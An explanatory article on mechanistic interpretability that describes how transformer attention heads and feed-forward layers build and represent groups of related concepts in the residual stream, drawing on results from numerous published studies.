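# How transformer layers build and represent groups of related concepts in the residual stream

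## The residual stream, features and groups of concepts

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token in its input, the model carries a vector, which is a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to that vector. Related concepts, such as film genres, emotions or kinds of animal, tend to occupy related places in the space of these vectors. Attention layers help build this arrangement by bringing in information from other tokens, and feed-forward layers add concepts based on the combined information. What the concepts in a group have in common can then raise the probability of words that fit their theme. Researchers can read much of this from a model's internal vectors, but showing that the model relies on what they find is harder and requires different experiments.

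### One token through one block

Most people would complete the sentence "The director finished her new horror" with "film". A model given this text first looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each token. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself; all layers communicate by reading from it and adding to it. The vector may have a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

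Each block starts with an attention layer, which consists of several heads working in parallel. At the position of "horror", each head computes a "query" from the vector there and a "key" from the vector at each position up to and including "horror". The match between the query and the keys determines a list of weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies each position's vector by another matrix, averages the results using these weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the product to the vector at "horror". A head that puts most of its weight on "director" could therefore copy information about film-making to the position of "horror". The matrices that determine the weights are separate from those that determine what the head copies.

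The feed-forward layer then processes this position alone. It multiplies the updated vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron's activity) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix, which produces a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron. Since the updated vector now contains information about both "director" and "horror", the layer can respond to the combination and add a vector that favours "film".

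Write h for the vector that enters the block. The two steps are

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, is the feed-forward layer, and Attn also takes in the vectors at earlier positions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll these equations over all layers: at any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus the sum of every attention and feed-forward output so far. That sum is what allows a researcher to ask what one layer, or one head, contributed.

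After the last block the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of a token y, and from it the probability, is

score(y) = u(y) · h_final

P(y) = exp(score(y)) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

where u(y) is the token's row. A vector added just before this step therefore changes each token's score by its dot product with that token's row. An increase in the scores of certain tokens that comes about in this way is promotion. A vector added earlier has this direct effect too, but later layers also read it and respond, so its full effect can be quite different. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each read. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring matrices and treat the rest as a scale factor that varies from input to input.

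### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being about cinema or a sentence being a question. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the residual stream, and the distance along that direction as the feature's strength. The residual stream vector h is then approximately a weighted sum of these directions, h ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where each aᵢ is a fixed direction and each zᵢ is the strength of that feature.

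The architecture gives some reason to expect features to be stored as directions. Layers write to the residual stream by adding and read from it by multiplying with a matrix, so a later neuron can read a feature stored along a direction in a single step. The individual coordinates have no special role, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions instead of trying to interpret individual coordinates.

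In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false as stated, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The results also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers recovered whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but whether it was "mine" or "yours" with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers can test a claim of this kind only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

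A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. The residual stream also receives output from far more neurons than it has dimensions. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to it. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the model stores more features than dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Each active feature then produces a weak signal along the directions of many others, but this interference stays small if few features are active at once.

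In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks that had to compress artificial features into a narrower layer and then recover them. When the network had five features, two dimensions and every feature active most of the time, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As features became active less often, the network began to store additional ones at other angles, and a nonlinear step at the output filtered out small amounts of interference. A purely linear network never stored these additional features. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons responding to several unrelated things, the usual evidence for superposition, can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

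Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and read each one with a dot product. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their proof allows the direction that writes a feature to differ from the direction that reads it, so related concepts can lie close together in the residual stream and still be read separately. Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. Reading "cat" with (1, −1) gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy. Reading "happy" with (0, 1) gives 0 for cat and 1 for happy.

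### Tools for reading and changing activations

A network's activations are the values inside it on a given input. The most direct way to read them is vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding, as if that vector were the final one, to see which tokens score highest. This works best near the end of the network, since earlier vectors may be in a format the unembedding does not fit. A "tuned lens" corrects for this with a learned transformation for each layer. A "Jacobian lens" instead estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the final vectors, averaged over many texts.

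A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict some property, such as whether a review is positive. Probes can succeed by memorising individual words, so careful researchers also train them on random labels and report how much better they do on the real ones. The difference-of-means method needs no training. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

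Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require a researcher to know in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, with a training penalty for using too many at once. People or other models then label each direction based on the texts that activate it. These directions are candidates for the model's features, but the training does not guarantee that they are the right ones. For detecting and steering concepts known in advance, *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, found that simple baselines work better than SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responded that SAEs can beat those baselines.

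Two further tools change the model's activations. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector, scaled up or down, to the residual stream and observe how the output shifts. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction and observe what the model can no longer do. They ablate a direction by subtracting from each activation its projection onto that direction.

### What can be decoded and what the model uses

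If a probe predicts a property from the activations, the information is there, but later layers may not use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes fuller evidence for a well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and it was most active only when the bridge was present. Both results concern decoding, but researchers also intervened on the feature. When they fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature can affect the model's output.

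In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a probe reads differ from those the model uses. They took a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively, and split the model's activations into SAE features. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The top 100 on the two lists had only 12 features in common. Removing 16 shared features flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Random features are a lenient control, since most SAE features are inactive on any given text and removing them has almost no effect. When the features were chosen on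 one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The shared features still had the larger effect, but the margin is modest and the result comes from one probe in one model.

Activations can also affect a model's output without being easy to decode. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores the removed information, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. For groups of concepts, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the general concept behind a specific one is linearly decodable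 in all four models it examined, but that in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions often had only weak control over the next word.

### What makes a group, and what is at its centre

When researchers say that a model groups certain concepts, they may mean any of three things. The distance or angle between the concepts' activations or directions may be small. Their features may be active on the same texts. Or they may have similar effects on the output, promoting the same tokens.

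These criteria can disagree, so a group found by one may not meet the other two. Features for "horror" and "popcorn" might often be active in the same cinema review but promote different next words. Features for "frightening" in English and in German text might lie close together, though they would rarely be active at once and would promote words of different languages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) distinguishes features that detect X in the text from say(X) features, which cause the model to produce X. Both are about X, but only say(X) features belong in a group defined by effect on the output.

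The centre of a group can also mean several things. It can be the mean of the members' vectors, which exists for any set of vectors, related or not. Methods that divide activation space into regions use this kind of mean, called the centroid. The centre can also be the parent concept, such as "bird" for a group that includes "owl", if the model represents that concept separately. Or it can be the theme of the words that the group promotes, which someone has to name after looking at a list of tokens.

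### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with texts about horror films at (4, 1), texts about comedies at (4, −1), and the average of all text at (1, 0). The mean of the two genres is (4, 0), and subtracting the average of all text gives a difference of means of (3, 0). Strictly, one should subtract the average of text that is not about these genres. Using all text shortens the result but doesn't change its direction, because the average of all text lies on the line between the genre mean and the average of the other text. The two genres differ from their mean only along the second axis, by +1 for horror films and −1 for comedies.

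How close two concepts are depends on where you measure from. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. For horror and comedy, it is 0.88 measured from the origin, 0.80 from the average of all text, and −1 from the group's own mean.

Now give four tokens unembedding rows: "film" (1, 0), "scary" (0.5, 1), "funny" (0.5, −1) and "invoice" (0, 0). Their scores are:

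| Position | film | scary | funny | invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average text (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group mean (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Horror (4, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Comedy (4, −1) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Steering average text with (3, 0) moves it to the group mean. This raises the score of "film" by 3, which multiplies its odds relative to "invoice" by about 20. The odds of "scary" and "funny" relative to "invoice" each rise by a factor of about 4.5. Because the shared direction promotes both genres' words equally, the preference for one genre comes from the second axis, which makes "scary" about seven times as likely as "funny" at the horror position. Ablating the first axis removes the advantage of "film" over "invoice" but leaves the lead of "scary" over "funny" unchanged.

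The group mean (4, 0) and the difference of means (3, 0) point the same way here only because the average of all text lies on the first axis. If that average were (1, 2), the difference would be (3, −2), and steering with it would favour comedy. The position of the parent concept also can't be worked out from these numbers. A text about film genres in general might be at (4, 0) or elsewhere, and a researcher who labelled the shared direction by its top token would probably call it "cinema".

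## How attention brings related words together

Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions. A head can collect information about a theme from several related words and add it to the vector at the current position. It is less clear that individual heads specialise in particular themes, because most heads seem to do several things and others often compensate when one is removed.

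### Where a head reads and what it copies

The matrices that determine where a head reads are the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K. Those that determine what it copies are the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O. Write x_j for the vector at the current position and x_k for the vector at a position up to and including j. The head computes

score(j, k) = (x_j W_Q) · (x_k W_K) / √d

weight(j, k) = exp(score(j, k)) / (sum of exp(score) over all k up to j)

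output(j) = sum over k of weight(j, k) × x_k W_V W_O

where d is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, follow the usual practice of calling the first pair the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit.

Suppose that a model has read "director", "scene" and "Tuesday", and that their vectors have components of 1, 1 and 0 along a direction for cinema. If a head's scores for the first two are 1.5 higher than for the third, the weights come out at about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Assuming that the value and output matrices copy the cinema component unchanged, and leaving out the current token itself, the head writes

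0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

With equal weights, the head would write 0.67. The query and key matrices matter more when related words are scarce. If only one of ten earlier tokens were about cinema, the head would write 0.10 with equal weights and 0.33 with the same advantage of 1.5.

Averaging also removes details on which the related words differ. If the two cinema words had components of +1 and −1 along a direction that separates horror from comedy, equal weights would cancel these components and leave only the shared theme. Because the weights always add up to one, more cinema words can't raise the cinema component above 1. A stronger signal has to come from several heads or from the feed-forward layers.

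The attention weights alone don't show what a head contributes. If the value and output matrices map the cinema direction to zero, the head writes nothing about cinema, however much it attends to "director". If they reverse the direction, the head makes words about cinema less likely. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore interprets the parts of a head separately. In one head of Llama-3.2-1B, a query channel concerns festivals, a key channel concerns months and holidays, and two value channels concern Christmas and Halloween. This head appears to read and write within one theme.

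### How training produces topic structure

*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) presents an early theory of why a model would learn to attend to related words. The model had a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer, residual connection or normalisation. It had to fill in masked words in artificial documents, whose vocabulary was divided into topics that shared no words. Each document combined a few topics, and each word was a random draw from one of them. Word order carried no information, so the only useful clue was the topics of the visible words.

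Li and colleagues worked out the best solution with different parts of this model frozen. When they kept the attention weights equal and trained only the embeddings, pairs of words from the same topic had larger dot products, on average, than pairs from different topics. They then froze the embeddings, giving each word its own axis so that no two words were similar, and trained the value matrix, again with equal attention. In the best value matrix, each visible word raises the scores of words in its own topic more than those of other words.

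Finally, they held this value matrix fixed and worked out the best attention weights. Words should on average attend more to their own topic than to others, provided documents contain enough topics. It doesn't matter how a head divides its attention among the words of one topic, because the value matrix adds up all the attention the topic receives. The proofs assume infinitely long documents and a squared-error loss, but experiments with finite documents and the usual cross-entropy loss produced similar patterns.

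Embeddings and attention can compensate for each other. Training only the embeddings, or only the value matrix, gave a loss just slightly higher than training everything. When Li and colleagues trained all the attention matrices together, the value matrix, which determines what a head copies, grew first, over about 400 steps. The query and key matrices, which determine where the head reads from, stayed near zero during that time. The gradient for the key matrix is proportional to the query matrix and vice versa, so both grow slowly if both start near zero.

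Li and colleagues tested the theory on real text by sorting words from Wikipedia into 100 topics and examining five trained models. They divided the average similarity between words within a topic by the average similarity between words from different topics, and calculated the same ratio for attention. A ratio above 1 means that similarity or attention is higher, on average, between words from the same topic.

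| Model | Embedding similarity (cosine) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT before training | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The untrained model shows that the structure comes from training. The large embedding ratios are hard to compare because the ratio grows very large when unrelated words have a similarity close to zero. The words were also easy cases, since Li and colleagues removed common function words, kept only the words most typical of each topic and gave each word a single topic. When they included more words per topic, the attention ratios fell in all five models, for example from 1.40 to 1.22 in RoBERTa.

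The theory depends on words from the same topic occurring together, a pattern that may also explain how models arrange general and specific concepts. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to natural text. It focuses on early training because several important abilities emerge then and persist.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. If the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing" (for the bird "waxwing") have occurred before and "w" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes the model more likely to predict "ax" next. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced such heads back to the training examples that strengthened them. A score based on both where a head attends and what it copies identified these examples better than a score based only on where it attends.

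Ren and colleagues looked for heads that raise the scores of related words, not only repeated ones. Such a "semantic induction head" would attend to "pen" and raise the score of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. They examined the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B on scientific abstracts with labelled relations between entities, such as "part of" and "used for". When a head attended strongly to the first item of a pair, they projected its output onto the vocabulary and measured how much it raised the score of the second item relative to other words already in the text. For grammatical relations between verbs and their subjects or objects, some heads scored close to 0.3. When they replaced the second item with an arbitrary token, all heads scored below 0.1.

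Each of the seven semantic relations involved 5 to 15 heads, and some heads were involved in several relations. Ren and colleagues replaced the entities' names with single capital letters, so the heads couldn't use the meanings of those names. The heads must have responded to how the sentence connected two items, which is different from bringing together words with a shared theme.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that heads copy meanings. The study found two largely separate sets of heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Token copying heads copy the next token, whereas concept copying heads copy a whole word or name, even one that spans several tokens.

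Feucht and colleagues tested whether individual attention heads copy a whole name or only the next token. They wrote prompts containing a series of random tokens followed by a name, then the same random tokens again. In a second version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the original prompt, at the last random token before the name was due to repeat, and inserted it into the second version. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of the name's first token. A head that copies the whole name should also raise the probability of the second token once the first is in place. The average increase for the second token is the concept copying score. For the token copying score, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the increase in probability for the next token.

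Individual heads have only small effects on this test. The top concept copying head in Llama-2-7b scored 0.0011, which is about a tenth of a percentage point and roughly ten times the runner-up's score. The heads don't seem to copy arbitrary lists of tokens, since the largest increase for the second of several random tokens was at most a third as large as for names.

Feucht and colleagues also calculated a last-token matching score, which is a head's average attention to the final token of the name just before the name repeats. Earlier research had found that information about a whole word tends to collect at its last token, so a head that copies concepts should read from there. In Llama-2-7b, this score had a correlation of 0.44 with concept copying, and attention to the next token had a correlation of 0.63 with token copying.

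They then ablated the top heads of each type by replacing their outputs with the average over ordinary text. The model had to continue lists of words with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Task | Without concept copying heads | Without token copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
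| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. With 32 token copying heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Ablating token copying heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token copying heads may help with meaning too.

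In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept copying heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced a Chinese word with the Spanish word's meaning. The heads must therefore carry something close to the concept, which later layers can express in the language that the context requires. Inserting the outputs of other heads, which represent the task, changed the language but not the meaning. The two roles overlap, though, since in both Llama models the same head ranked highest for both concept copying and representing the task.

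The weights of these heads can also reveal groups of related words. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of concept copying heads to transform vectors from Llama-2-7b and then tested analogies such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" = "Beijing". The nearest neighbour of the result was the correct word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The weights of token copying heads instead picked out spelling and word form, as in "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". Different heads can therefore read different groupings from the same residual stream.

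### Heads that write words from one subject

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) searches for heads whose outputs favour words from a single area. Its method, matching pursuit, approximates a head's outputs as a sum of a few rows of the unembedding. It first finds the token whose row best matches the outputs across many prompts, fits the outputs with that row, and subtracts the fit. It then searches for the token whose row best matches what is left. After each new choice, it refits the outputs using all the chosen rows together.

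Vocabulary projection amounts to the first step of matching pursuit on a single example. Its lists often contain near-duplicates because it doesn't subtract what the first token already accounts for. For one head in Mistral-7B, vocabulary projection returned "American", "Americans" and "America", while matching pursuit returned "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". The top five tokens for another head were all months, and those for a third, which Basile and colleagues labelled "politics", were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton".

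To find heads for a chosen subject, they ranked heads by how much of the variation in each head's output tokens from that subject alone could explain. Reversing the sign of the top eight heads' outputs, or 0.8% of all heads in Mistral-7B, noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on trivia questions whose answer was a country. Accuracy on other questions fell more slowly as more heads were reversed. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by vocabulary projection reduced accuracy equally on both kinds of question, so those heads were important but not specific to countries.

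Basile and colleagues obtained larger effects with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which writes captions for images. When they reversed 16 heads for colour, the captions contained 18% as many colour words as before, while a standard measure of caption quality fell only to 91% of its original value. Reversing 16 random heads slightly increased the number of colour words. Multiplying the outputs of 32 colour heads by five raised the number to 2.4 times the original.

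Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If a head adds a vector v, removing it subtracts v, but reversing it subtracts 2v, which pushes the model against the subject. These results show that a few heads are enough to control a subject, but not how much the model normally depends on them. Reversing many heads can also do general damage. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another image model, reversing 32 random heads reduced accuracy on traffic signs to 38% of its original level.

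### Heads that settle the meaning of ambiguous words

The word "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", depending on the word before it. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how attention heads that use such cues develop during training, using published versions of the Pythia models saved at many stages. For 504 pairs of sentences, they compared the distance between a word's vectors in the two sentences with people's ratings of how related its two meanings were. At the end of training, the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and 52% for a model with 410 million.

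Performance rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of the 143,000 in training. In the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 began to attend to the cue word at about the same time. One eventually gave it 76% of its attention on average, but the cue always came directly before the ambiguous word, so this head could have been attending to the previous token regardless of its meaning. When Rivière and Trott separated the cue from the ambiguous word, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head mostly attended to "of". The other head still attended to "friendly", but neither attended consistently to other kinds of cues, such as the verb in "swung the bat". In the 410M model, several heads did fairly well on both tests.

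Rivière and Trott then disabled the query and key matrices of these heads, so the heads could still copy but could no longer choose positions by content. The 14M model lost about 21 percentage points more of its original performance than when they did the same to other heads in the layer. In the 410M model, the difference was less than one point on average and disappeared in the layer that performed best. The larger model thus had heads that responded more generally to cues, but it depended much less on any one head. Rivière and Trott did not test whether these heads treat ambiguous words differently from unambiguous ones, such as "pork" in "marinated pork".

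### Whether a head has a topic

Labelling a head "months" or "colours" depends on the texts and word lists the researcher used. Before saying that a head has a topic, we would want to know that it does the same thing on other texts and does little else. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and found only 14 that plausibly had a single role. Another eight had one role with minor exceptions, and 82% of the heads had several roles. According to the study, the difference between single-role and multi-role heads is a matter of degree.

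Researchers can mislabel what an attention head does even when its effect is consistent. Earlier researchers had identified heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that favour true answers when the prompt contains a false statement, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, changed the prompts to make the statements true. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the stated answer by ten, both models gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time. The heads had been suppressing copying whether or not the statement was true.

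Campregher and colleagues also found that a head's effect can depend on the subject of the answer. Two heads in Pythia-6.9B supported the false answer in some categories and the true one in others. One supported the false answer for locations and the true one for languages. Its average effect across all questions was close to zero, so a study of averages alone would have missed it. Another head mattered for answers in the category "organisation", but its matrices most favoured words about food, clothing and hobbies. The topic suggested by a head's weights can therefore differ from the topic on which the head has a measured effect.

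### How other heads compensate

Ablation can understate what a head contributes, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. If a head directly adds 1.0 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the final score by only 0.6, the rest of the model has restored 0.4. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Other components partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers.

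Part of this compensation comes from heads that normally counteract the ones researchers remove. In GPT-2 small, certain heads copy the person's name needed to complete the sentence, and two later "negative" heads lower that name's score. When researchers remove the copying heads, the negative heads attend less to the name and lower its score less. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these two heads account for 39% of the compensation. They are also the two heads in GPT-2 that had appeared to favour true answers.

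*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that calling this opposition a repair is misleading, because it already exists in the intact model. The study also treats each ablation as a dose, because setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average change it by different amounts, sometimes beyond its normal range. With either method, if removing a head for some theme has little effect, other heads may carry the same theme, a component that opposed the head may now push back less, or the head may never have mattered. To tell these apart, researchers have to remove several heads together or measure how the later heads change.

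### From small models to larger ones

Compensation seems to become more complicated as models grow. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared changes in the induction scores of heads in two Pythia models. In the 14M model, the largest change was about 0.1 and most heads changed in the same direction. In the 160M model, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger. Together with the results on ambiguous words, this suggests that studying only the smallest models would lead us to overestimate how much depends on a single head.

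There is less evidence on whether heads also become more specialised in larger models. Campregher and colleagues found stronger differences between subjects in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2, but these models differ in design and training data as well as size. Basile and colleagues reversed the top eight heads for digits in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and in a 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model kept 97% of its original accuracy on handwritten digits, while the smaller one kept 69%. With 16 heads reversed, the two were almost equal, at 26% and 28%. The larger model may spread digit recognition over more heads, but the two versions were also built on different language models.

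## How feed-forward layers write and promote concepts

A feed-forward layer can strengthen a theme, whereas an attention head that copies a theme unchanged can't make it stronger than it was in the words it copies from. Many of the fixed vectors that the layer's neurons add to the residual stream raise the scores of words with a common theme, such as drinks or units of measurement. However, one vector often combines several unrelated themes, and the words whose scores it raises don't always show what it does in the model.

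### Neurons as keys and values

Let x be the vector that a feed-forward layer reads at one position. Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a value vector vᵢ, which it writes. Leaving out constant terms, the neuron's activation and the layer's output are

mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … (one term per neuron)

where f is a nonlinear function. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares this sum to a key-value memory, which matches an input against a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values stored with them. The paper proposes that each key responds to certain patterns in the text, and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. In a standard memory of this kind, as in attention, the weights add up to one. Feed-forward layers don't have this restriction, so several neurons that write the same theme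 can reinforce one another.

Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have a second input vector gᵢ. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, the activation is then a product:

mᵢ = Swish(x · gᵢ) × (x · kᵢ)

Swish is close to zero for very negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. The first factor therefore determines whether the neuron is strongly active. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another.

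### From a value vector to a word's probability

Suppose a neuron adds m·v to the residual stream vector h. The score of a token w changes from u(w) · h to u(w) · h + m u(w) · v, where u(w) is the token's row of the unembedding. A token's unnormalised probability is the exponential of its score, so

exp(u(w) · (h + m v)) = exp(u(w) · h) × exp(m u(w) · v)

A neuron with activation m and value vector v multiplies the unnormalised probability of token w by exp(m u(w) · v), where u(w) is the token's output embedding. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to interpret individual neurons. The term u(w) · v depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can calculate it without running the model. The input affects only m, which is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so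 the value vector ranks the vocabulary in a fixed order. The size of m determines how strongly the layer applies that ranking, and a negative m reverses it.

If a neuron has m = 2 and its value vector gives "coffee" a score of 1.5 and "granite" a score of 0.1, it multiplies the unnormalised probability of "coffee" by exp(3) ≈ 20.1 and that of "granite" by exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22. If both words started at 1% and the vector gave every other token a score of zero, "coffee" would rise to about 16.8% and "granite" to only 1.02%. Each of the other tokens would lose about 16% of its probability, even though its own score would not change. With m = −2, the neuron would divide the unnormalised probability of "coffee" by 20.1.

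The formula applies to any vector added to the residual stream, including the centroid of a region of activation space. Like the equations for the whole model, it leaves out layer normalisation. To check whether this omission matters, Geva and colleagues listed the top 30 tokens for each value vector in GPT-2 with and without normalisation. The two lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with almost no overlap for random vectors.

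### Reading the value vectors of two models

Geva and colleagues tested whether value vectors represent concepts that people can recognise. They sampled ten vectors from each layer of a 12-layer GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students in language processing read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and noted any pattern that at least four tokens shared. They did the same for random vectors with a matching mean and standard deviation, and for the complete outputs of feed-forward layers.

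| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

A vector's effect on the output can define a group of related words. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promoted "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours".

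The random vectors serve as a baseline, because people can find patterns in almost any list of 30 words. The gap between value vectors and random vectors was wider for patterns of meaning. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the value vectors' top tokens fit such a pattern, compared with 4% for random vectors. In WikiLM, the only patterns in the random vectors were names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. The students probably missed some real patterns, because the task was hard and some themes, such as European villages near rivers, require specialist knowledge.

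The figures for value vectors and whole-layer outputs exclude patterns of function words and punctuation. Including them would raise the whole-layer figures to 46% and 39.4% but hardly change those for single vectors. Whole-layer outputs are probably harder to interpret because each is a sum of so many vectors. The ten largest terms in the sum typically account for only about 5% of the total size of all the terms, so a single theme rarely dominates.

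### Promotion and suppression

A layer can make a word the model's leading candidate by raising that word's score or by lowering the scores of its rivals. To distinguish these, Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary before and after each feed-forward layer, using 2,000 examples from Wikipedia, and looked for two kinds of event. In a saturation event, the model's final prediction moves into first place and stays there, as when "dog" rises from third to first. In an elimination event, the leading word loses its place, as when "cow" falls from first to fifth. For each example, they chose the layer where the leading word fell furthest.

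They then calculated how much each of the layer's ten largest terms changed that word's score. In a 24-layer version of GPT-2, the averages over all events were:

| Word | Largest increase | Mean change | Largest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to first place and stays | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Falls from first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

The words that fell had a mean score change close to zero, so they fell mostly because other words overtook them. In WikiLM, the mean was close to zero for both groups, but the largest increase was 1.2 for words that rose and 0.5 for words that fell. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words and rarely by eliminating them. This conclusion describes the net effect of a few large terms. Individual neurons often lowered a word's score by several points, and in the last few layers some of the largest terms strongly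 lowered the leading word's score.

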